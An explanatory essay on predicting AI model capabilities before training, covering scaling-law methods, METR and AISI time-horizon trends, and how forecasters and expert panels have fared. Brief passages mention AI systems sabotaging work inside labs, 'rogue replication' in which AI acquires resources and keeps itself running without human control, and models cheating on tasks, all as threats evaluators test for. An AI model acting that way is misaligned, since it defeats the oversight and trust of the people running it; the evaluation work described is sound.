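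When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it was "still exploring" the model's capabilities. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model lay at the "next order of magnitude" on the company's scaling trend. Chen was describing a finished model, and he did not refer to a score on any particular test.

The closest later parallel comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. *About Delphi* reports that the team's preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, and that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. The team uses the same process to forecast scores on HumanEval and two other tests. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team also registered a loss of 2.252 before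 launching a larger model, whose final loss was slightly lower. Both runs used about 10²³ operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of what Google had used for PaLM by 2022.

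## Experiments in predicting task scores before a model exists

A developer with a good forecast of loss still has to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Researchers have tested several ways to do this since 2023, mostly on open models trained with a small fraction of a frontier run's compute. Typical errors range from about two percentage points on tests where small models already do reasonably well to twenty or more on tests they can hardly do at all.

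### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where small models do no better than chance on a task but scores rise sharply above a certain model size. If these jumps are real, researchers can't predict them from small trial models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers, and that a sudden rise on one measure can be smooth on another, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) recount in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

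A steady gain in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden jump in the final score. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect one. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will produce a perfect answer in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per token, it will succeed in 11% of attempts, and at 95%, in 60%.

A smoother measure does not always remove the jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work on improvements that stayed "stubbornly emergent". The strict grade may also be the relevant one for safety, because a cyberattack with nine correct steps out of ten will often fail. A company therefore needs to know when its models will start to get all ten right.

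### From compute to loss to score

Many researchers forecast a score in two stages, first predicting a loss and then converting it into a score. Meta used this approach for Llama 3, but only for one test, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, according to Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Bhagia and colleagues extended it to eight multiple-choice tests and made it cheaper. Their method relies on a "ladder" of small models with the same design and data mixture as the planned one:

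1. Train sixteen small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data for each size.
2. Measure each model's *task loss* on a test. This is like ordinary loss, but it covers only the text of the correct answers.
3. Fit the formula: task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Then put in the planned model's N and D to predict its task loss.
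4. Fit an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 points from the finished ladder models and from snapshots saved during their training.
5. Put the predicted task loss into that curve to get a predicted accuracy.

The targets were two open models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The largest ladder run used about 1/200 of the larger target's compute, and the whole ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both models came within 2 points of the actual accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

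When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. Predicting loss first may not be essential, though. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a one-stage law in which accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows training compute predictably.

An accurate loss forecast did not guarantee an accurate score forecast. For the larger target model, the predicted task loss on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, had a relative error of less than 1%, while the predicted accuracy had a relative error of about 8%. On CommonsenseQA, the relative error was almost 19% for loss but only 5% for accuracy, probably because the curve relating loss to accuracy is so flat there that large differences in loss barely change the score.

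Bhagia and colleagues tested their predictions under favourable conditions. They left out two well-known tests because the results were too noisy, and their targets were base models that had not gone through the last stage of pretraining or any post-training. The answer format also helped. They took the model's answer to be the option whose full text it assigned the highest probability. In the more familiar format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter, models show no real ability until they have several billion parameters, so the small models in the ladder would have provided almost nothing to extrapolate from.

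Errors in predicted accuracy tended to be larger on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more over its last ten snapshots (a correlation of 0.82). A developer could measure this fluctuation before the large training run to judge how much to trust each forecast, and widen its stated range accordingly.

More flexible methods can predict scores more accurately if they have more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that learns from the training histories of open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for logistic curves. But it extrapolates from scores the model has already achieved, so it is better suited to early warning during a training run than to forecasting before one.

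### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

Suppose a developer has found that the score on some test follows this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(60 × (loss − midpoint)))

In an invented example, a model's score is 1/(1 + e^(60 × (loss − midpoint))), where the midpoint is the loss at which the model gets half the tasks right and 60 sets how steep the curve is. If the developer predicts a loss exactly at the midpoint, it will forecast a score of 50%. If the true loss turns out 0.02 higher, the exponent is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 and the score is about 23%. If the true loss is 0.02 lower, the score is about 77%.

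| Forecast score | Actual score if loss is 0.02 higher | Actual score if loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 7% | 45% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |
| 95% | 85% | 98% |

The forecast error is largest in the middle of the curve, but the upper rows matter more for safety. A company that forecasts a score of 5% may decide it has nothing to prepare for, and then end up with a model that scores 15%.

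An error of 0.02 is realistic. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model came within 0.2% of the final loss, but the average error across seven larger runs in the same series was 0.018, according to *Meta Models* (2026). A newer statistical method in that paper halved the average error to 0.009, but its error for the largest run was 0.032. On the invented curve, an error of that size would turn a forecast of 50% into 13% or 87%.

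On a gentler curve, with a steepness of 10, the same error of 0.02 would move the 50% forecast by only 5 points. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the steepness, and it can get one only if some of its trial models are already on the rising part of the curve.

### Why many scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring at which multiple-choice results lose their regular relationship with compute. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and examined each question separately. The log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions showed a correlation above 0.75, but this fell to 40% when the researchers divided the probability of the right answer by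 the total probability of all the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from the loss on the right answer because they also depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. For example, a model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model answers correctly. If nearly all of it falls on one wrong option, the model gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is the same.

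Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts do not cancel out over many questions, so a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. In their data, these probabilities tended to rise with the probability of the right answer, but they varied by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2-point errors that Bhagia and colleagues achieved on tests of the same type. A likely explanation is that a total score can be fairly predictable within one family of models with a fixed recipe, even when results on individual questions are not.

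Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly along a line that a forecaster could extend. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret.

The 39% figure probably underestimates the share of tasks whose scores could be forecast. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted a task with a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure, even though the ladder method fits S-curves. Their data also come from only two research projects, and they say better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

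Their other results are more worrying for a developer, because ordinary experimental choices changed the trend. They compared ten tasks that both projects had used and found clearly different patterns on three. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation set used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets appeared to give better results for the same loss.

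*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. A developer can use the same data for all its trial models, but it will find this much harder when comparing a planned model with last year's, since the new model may well be trained on different data.

### Tasks at which every small model fails

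OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 left out problems that some of its small models had never solved. Any method that needs a score above zero to extrapolate has the same gap. Researchers can get around it by making the task easier until small models show some ability, then working back to the original task. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Snell and colleagues did this in 2024 by fine-tuning a family of models on varying amounts of data from the task and fitting a law to the amount of data.

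Van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford, use three kinds of hint instead. The simplest puts the first part of a worked solution into the prompt, reworded so that it does not give away the final answer. Another shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. The third combines the small model with a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution, so that both influence each token of the answer. In all three, the researchers can vary the amount of help continuously, starting from zero.

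They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that extra help has much the same effect as extra compute. They could therefore fit one formula to all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy = the larger of F and [L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)]

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. F is the near-zero score of a model that cannot do the task, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and the β terms are constants. The researchers forecast a large model's score without help by entering its compute and setting H to zero.

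The main test used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained with less than 10²² operations solved at most about 2% of the problems without help. The teacher method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. Its forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² operations reduced that error by only one point.

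Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the standard forecasts were too inaccurate to be useful. For example, using only two small Qwen2.5 models, the standard method predicted that the largest Qwen2.5 model would solve nearly every problem in a school mathematics competition, but it solved 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

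These are forecasts of models that already existed, though the researchers kept the large models' scores out of the fit. Using one training run at each size instead of several raised the teacher method's average error on Delphi from 3.3 points to 10.2. The main comparison leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because the right forecast is then trivial. Those cases are of some interest to a safety team, since they would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

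Applying the method to dangerous capabilities would require a correct solution to each task, from which to draw hints. That seems feasible for cybersecurity, where a tester could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this approach for tasks with many steps but have not tried it on safety tests. A company would be reluctant to write down a complete worked solution for biological weapons.

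A small test may also miss harmful outputs that a model produces very rarely. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it, yet a million users asking one question each would see about ten. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Their method extrapolates from a small number of queries to a large one, whereas a forecast made before training has to extrapolate from small models to large ones. A developer could apply the method to its trial models but would still need a separate argument about how the rare behaviour changes with scale.

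### Forecasts built from public models

An outsider who cannot train a series of models of increasing size can use models that companies have already released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, a method for finding a few factors that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The first factor, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second factor gave more weight to reasoning and the third to programming.

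Within each family, the general factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but Ruan and colleagues assume that the same abilities then lead to the same score on a harder task, whichever family the model belongs to. This lets them fit the last link on models from many families at once:

log-odds of failure on the hard task ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

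The S terms are the model's scores on the three factors, and the other letters are constants. Ruan and colleagues report that a law fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools. They also registered their fitted laws in advance so that others could check them against later models.

The GPT-4 result is less of a forecast than it sounds, because the law uses GPT-4's scores on the simpler benchmarks, which nobody can measure before the model exists. A developer planning a new model would first have to predict its general ability. Pimpale and colleagues point out that extrapolating from compute with an older family's trend would underestimate that ability, because the trend leaves out algorithmic advances between families.

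Their own method fits a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. An S-curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score. In tests on 38 earlier models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models of each period, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. A method that used a general factor like Ruan's had the lowest error, 8.2 points, but the ratings were available for more of the leading models.

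In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast what the best agents would score in January 2026:

| Test | With a simple set-up | With the best known set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The upper SWE-Bench forecast was somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available that January, scored about 81% in Anthropic's own test, 6 points below the forecast. That error is in line with the method's past record. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to long reasoning.

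The difference between the columns matters more than the forecast's error. At the time of the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Better elicitation raised the same model's score by 29 points, about three times the typical forecasting error. A forecast that doesn't specify the set-up could therefore look right or wrong depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation.

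The method also gave very wide ranges for some dates. Its best estimate for when an agent would match the human expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a company to plan a training run around.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments predict the scores of base models or treat post-training as a fixed step, even though companies have quickly increased the compute they spend on RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But it also reports that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to its next reasoning model, o3.

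Khatri and colleagues propose a scaling law for this stage. For a given model and set of training tasks, performance follows an S-curve as RL compute grows, levelling off towards a ceiling. When they fitted the curve to the early part of a run and extended it, it closely matched the final result.

How much of the run a forecaster needs to see depends on how well the early part reveals the ceiling. Here is an invented example, in which C is the RL compute spent so far, G is the largest possible gain in score, and m is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain:

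gain = G / (1 + m/C)

Two runs, one with G = 40 points and m = 10 and the other with G = 80 points and m = 21, both gain 3.6 points after one unit of compute. After two units they have gained 6.7 and 7.0 points, a difference that test noise could easily hide from a forecaster. After 100 units, the first run has gained 36 points and the second 66.

The method uses results from the run itself, so it gives an early warning. To forecast the results in advance, a developer would have to run a small pilot with the same base model and tasks and hope the full run follows the same curve.

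*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a given amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after RL, and that this relationship becomes more consistent as the amount of RL increases. Loss was a weaker predictor of the score just before RL, when the model had only been fine-tuned on examples. A developer's loss forecast might therefore be a better guide to what a model could eventually do than to how it will perform straight after pretraining.

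This is compatible with Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's models improved for almost three years with little change in pretraining. The study compares models given the same amount of RL, whereas the companies were rapidly increasing RL and improving their methods. A developer would therefore have to state the planned RL compute and task types along with the expected loss, and revise the forecast if the RL compute or task types changed.

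For a safety decision, the highest score a base model could reach after post-training may be more useful than the most likely one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper boundary of what models attain instead of the average trend. Such a forecast would also cover some of what a thief or a later team might get out of the same weights.

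### From test scores to real harm

Researchers cannot tell from a test score alone, even one forecast perfectly, how much a model would help somebody do harm. They measure this help, called uplift, with experiments that compare two groups of people attempting the same task. One group has ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other also has the AI model. Such studies can take months, while companies release new models every few weeks.

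Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest estimating uplift from benchmark scores instead. They define it as a ratio U, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. The proposal is to take the older models for which uplift studies exist and fit a regression of this form:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

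The benchmarks might include graduate-level biology exams for biological risk, and tests of general coding and exploit writing for cybersecurity. Developers would then estimate a new version's uplift from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks, or when the estimate passed a set level.

Vaccaro and colleagues have not tested the idea, and there is very little data to test it on. Their review of public studies lists five that report ratios, nine in total, for tasks ranging from planning an attack to reconstructing a virus. Some of the studies are also small. In one with 15 teams, those with a model did slightly worse than those without (a ratio of 0.94, not statistically significant).

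The ratios are unstable even for a single model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but a later Anthropic report gave it 1.5 on the same type of task. Claude Opus 4, its much stronger successor, scored 2.5 in the later report. If two measurements of one model can differ by 0.6, it will be hard to detect the effect of any benchmark with a regression on nine such ratios.

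In the worst case, where people cannot do a task at all without the model, the denominator is also zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny, which makes sense for a measurement. But a regression on benchmark scores can never predict an infinite ratio, because a weighted sum of finite scores is always finite.

In these studies, researchers give volunteers harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks, explaining at least a quarter of the variation. That minimum could still leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

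The proposal assumes that the model exists and that somebody has tested it. For an advance forecast, a developer would have to put predicted scores into the regression, and the errors described earlier would carry over into the uplift estimate. Suppose, as another invented example, that the uplift ratio equals 1 plus three times the score on a single benchmark. A forecast score of 50% gives a ratio of 2.5. On the steep curve used earlier, an error of 0.02 in loss would change the score to 23% or 77%, and the ratio to 1.7 or 3.3. A developer with a threshold of 3 could not tell from the forecast whether the model would cross it.

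## How outside forecasters have done

Forecasters who do not train frontier models rarely know the compute, data or methods behind a training run, so they predict the best result that any model will have achieved by some date. Their record is evidence of how predictable capabilities are over calendar time. Since 2021 they have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, although some well-known forecasts were too high.

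Forecasters mostly either extend a measured trend or ask a panel for probabilities and dates, then combine the panel's answers, usually by taking the median.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters cite most often is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

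1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using tools. METR staff check the attempts for cheating and re-score them where necessary.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

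success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steep the curve is. The 50% time horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time depends heavily on which models are included. In January, METR (2026) published the doubling times below, along with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The last two columns extend each line by a year.

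| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| From 2023 on | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| From 2024 on | 89 days | 17 times | about 90 hours |

The choice of starting year alone changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

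A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from crossing this easier range.

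The doubling time holds up well against errors in the human times, meaning how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that METR had timed only roughly in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on 29 November. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a company with a capability threshold at a fixed horizon, that error would equal about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

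### When the tasks run out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning in May 2026 with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at no less than 16 hours. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires enough tasks that are too hard for the model. If a model solves nearly every long task, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the shape METR assumed for the curve relating success to task length. In January, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed humans on just five of them. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval ran from under 3 hours to about 12.

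In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster who had extended the coding trend to all AI research would have expected better results.

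### METR's projections for models that did not exist yet

METR has also used the trend to judge whether OpenAI's next models would be dangerous, which is close to an advance forecast by an outsider. Its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 covered sabotage by AI models inside the company, AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and "rogue replication", where AI systems acquire resources and keep themselves running without human control. METR thought further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to rogue replication or a tenfold research speedup unless the trend broke dramatically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this evaluation a big step forward in assessing near-future models.

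In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an upper limit on the time horizon OpenAI's models could reach in the following six months. It had measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for this model. METR resampled its data many times, getting a slightly different horizon for the model and growth rate for OpenAI's models each time. It extended each resulting trend forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already had a similar model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR took as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours, still short of what rogue replication or a tenfold research speedup would require.

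The projection appears to have held for OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Aigazine reported that METR's figure for it was roughly 6.5 hours. In March METR corrected a fitting error, which lowered its recent figures by up to a fifth.

The middle of the trend is harder to check because METR changed its task suite between November and early February. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November would have grown to about 4.2 hours by early February. The measured 6.5 hours looks well ahead of that, but the new suite would explain the whole difference if it lengthened the horizons of OpenAI's later models by 55%, as it did for GPT-5.

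A limit at the 97.5th percentile should fail only about once in forty times if the forecasting model is right, so one success is weak evidence that it is. METR also made the projection for OpenAI alone and assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. Mythos Preview, from a competitor, exceeded METR's limit of 13 hours 25 minutes in the same spring, so a government that had applied that limit to the whole industry would have been wrong.

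The slower of METR's trends, in which models' time horizons double every seven months, has consistently been too low. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four leading models of 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than that trend predicted.

### The British cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures a similar horizon for cybersecurity. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, and AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the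 second. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were substantially ahead of even the faster trend.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one it left out. That check tested how well the curve fit past models, and the next two models were still far above it. AISI says the curve is "not a future prediction", and it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

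AISI's tests also had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. It admits that this limit understates what models can do, but without it success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Anyone who uses these figures to forecast how close a model will come to a cyber threshold is therefore starting from an underestimate of unknown size.

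### What panels expected

A panel of forecasters can consider factors that a trend curve leaves out, such as a change in training methods, but its members may share a wrong assumption. In 2021, for example, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score a model would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters' median was 12.7%. The result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Google had trained a model on a large amount of mathematical text and let it reason step by step, which helped more than the forecasters had foreseen.

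The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs larger panels of experts and "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A later panel's median forecast was that models would score 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and models have reached 33%.

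The institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk bears more directly on capability thresholds. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, already matched such a team.

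The participants had therefore badly misjudged when a model would match virologists on a written test, which was one of the warning signs. Matching virologists on that test does not prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, so the participants' estimate of the danger may have been better than their estimate of the date.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was around 2026 for much of 2023 and 2024, and later moved to around 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several unrelated tests, including an old video game, and developers have little reason to build a model for that combination. The later date may therefore reflect the question's requirements more than the pace of AI progress.

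In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very rapid progress. It predicted a score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. Commenters in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), pointed out that the best score was about 75%, up from roughly 64% when the scenario appeared, so progress on that test had been about half as fast as predicted. One commenter read the scenario's fastest curve as implying an 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's November figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 30 minutes. The AI Futures Project graded its quantitative predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

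In November 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He says that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. His revision shows how quickly even specialists can change a forecast by several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that occurred. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so this one case does not show that his probabilities were poor.

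Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also surprised. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, so it starts where Greenblatt's ends.

Naam, who distrusts benchmark trends, disputes the authors' new dates. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

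The gap looks smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. A forecast that agents will complete "four-hour tasks" could therefore be right for one type of work and badly wrong for another in the same company.

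Naam's figures and METR's estimate for Anthropic can both be correct, because METR estimated how fast test scores were rising, while Naam looked at how much work the models could do reliably without supervision. A company's models could improve rapidly on tests while its staff still had to check most of their work.

### From a trend to a single run

Even an accurate trend predicts one company's next training run poorly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025, so a forecast based only on release month would have been the same for both. On METR's older task suite, their time horizons were 173 and 289 minutes, respectively. That difference equals about five months of progress on the seven-month trend, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

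METR and AISI also fit their trend lines to the most capable models of each period, which leaves out disappointing runs and models that companies never release. A developer starting a run does not yet know whether it will produce one of the most capable models, so the trend may not apply to it.

The forecast's only input is the release date, so it is the same whether the company plans to use ten times the compute of its last run or the same amount. It also misses changes between versions of the same model. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then a later one, which became the first model to finish a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A trend based on model names and release dates would treat both versions as one point.

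### What inside information adds

A developer can base its forecast on its actual compute, data and methods instead of the release date, and can also use results from its small trial models and from models the public has not seen. OpenAI gave METR some information of this kind for METR's November 2025 projection. It said that the model's abilities were consistent with the increase in effective training compute, and shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR did not verify these statements independently.

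METR had much more information for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers could see data on training and compute, and results from unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported that its progress since October 2025 was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate, which included the unreleased models, was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal results rule this out.

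The new estimate is still uncertain, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

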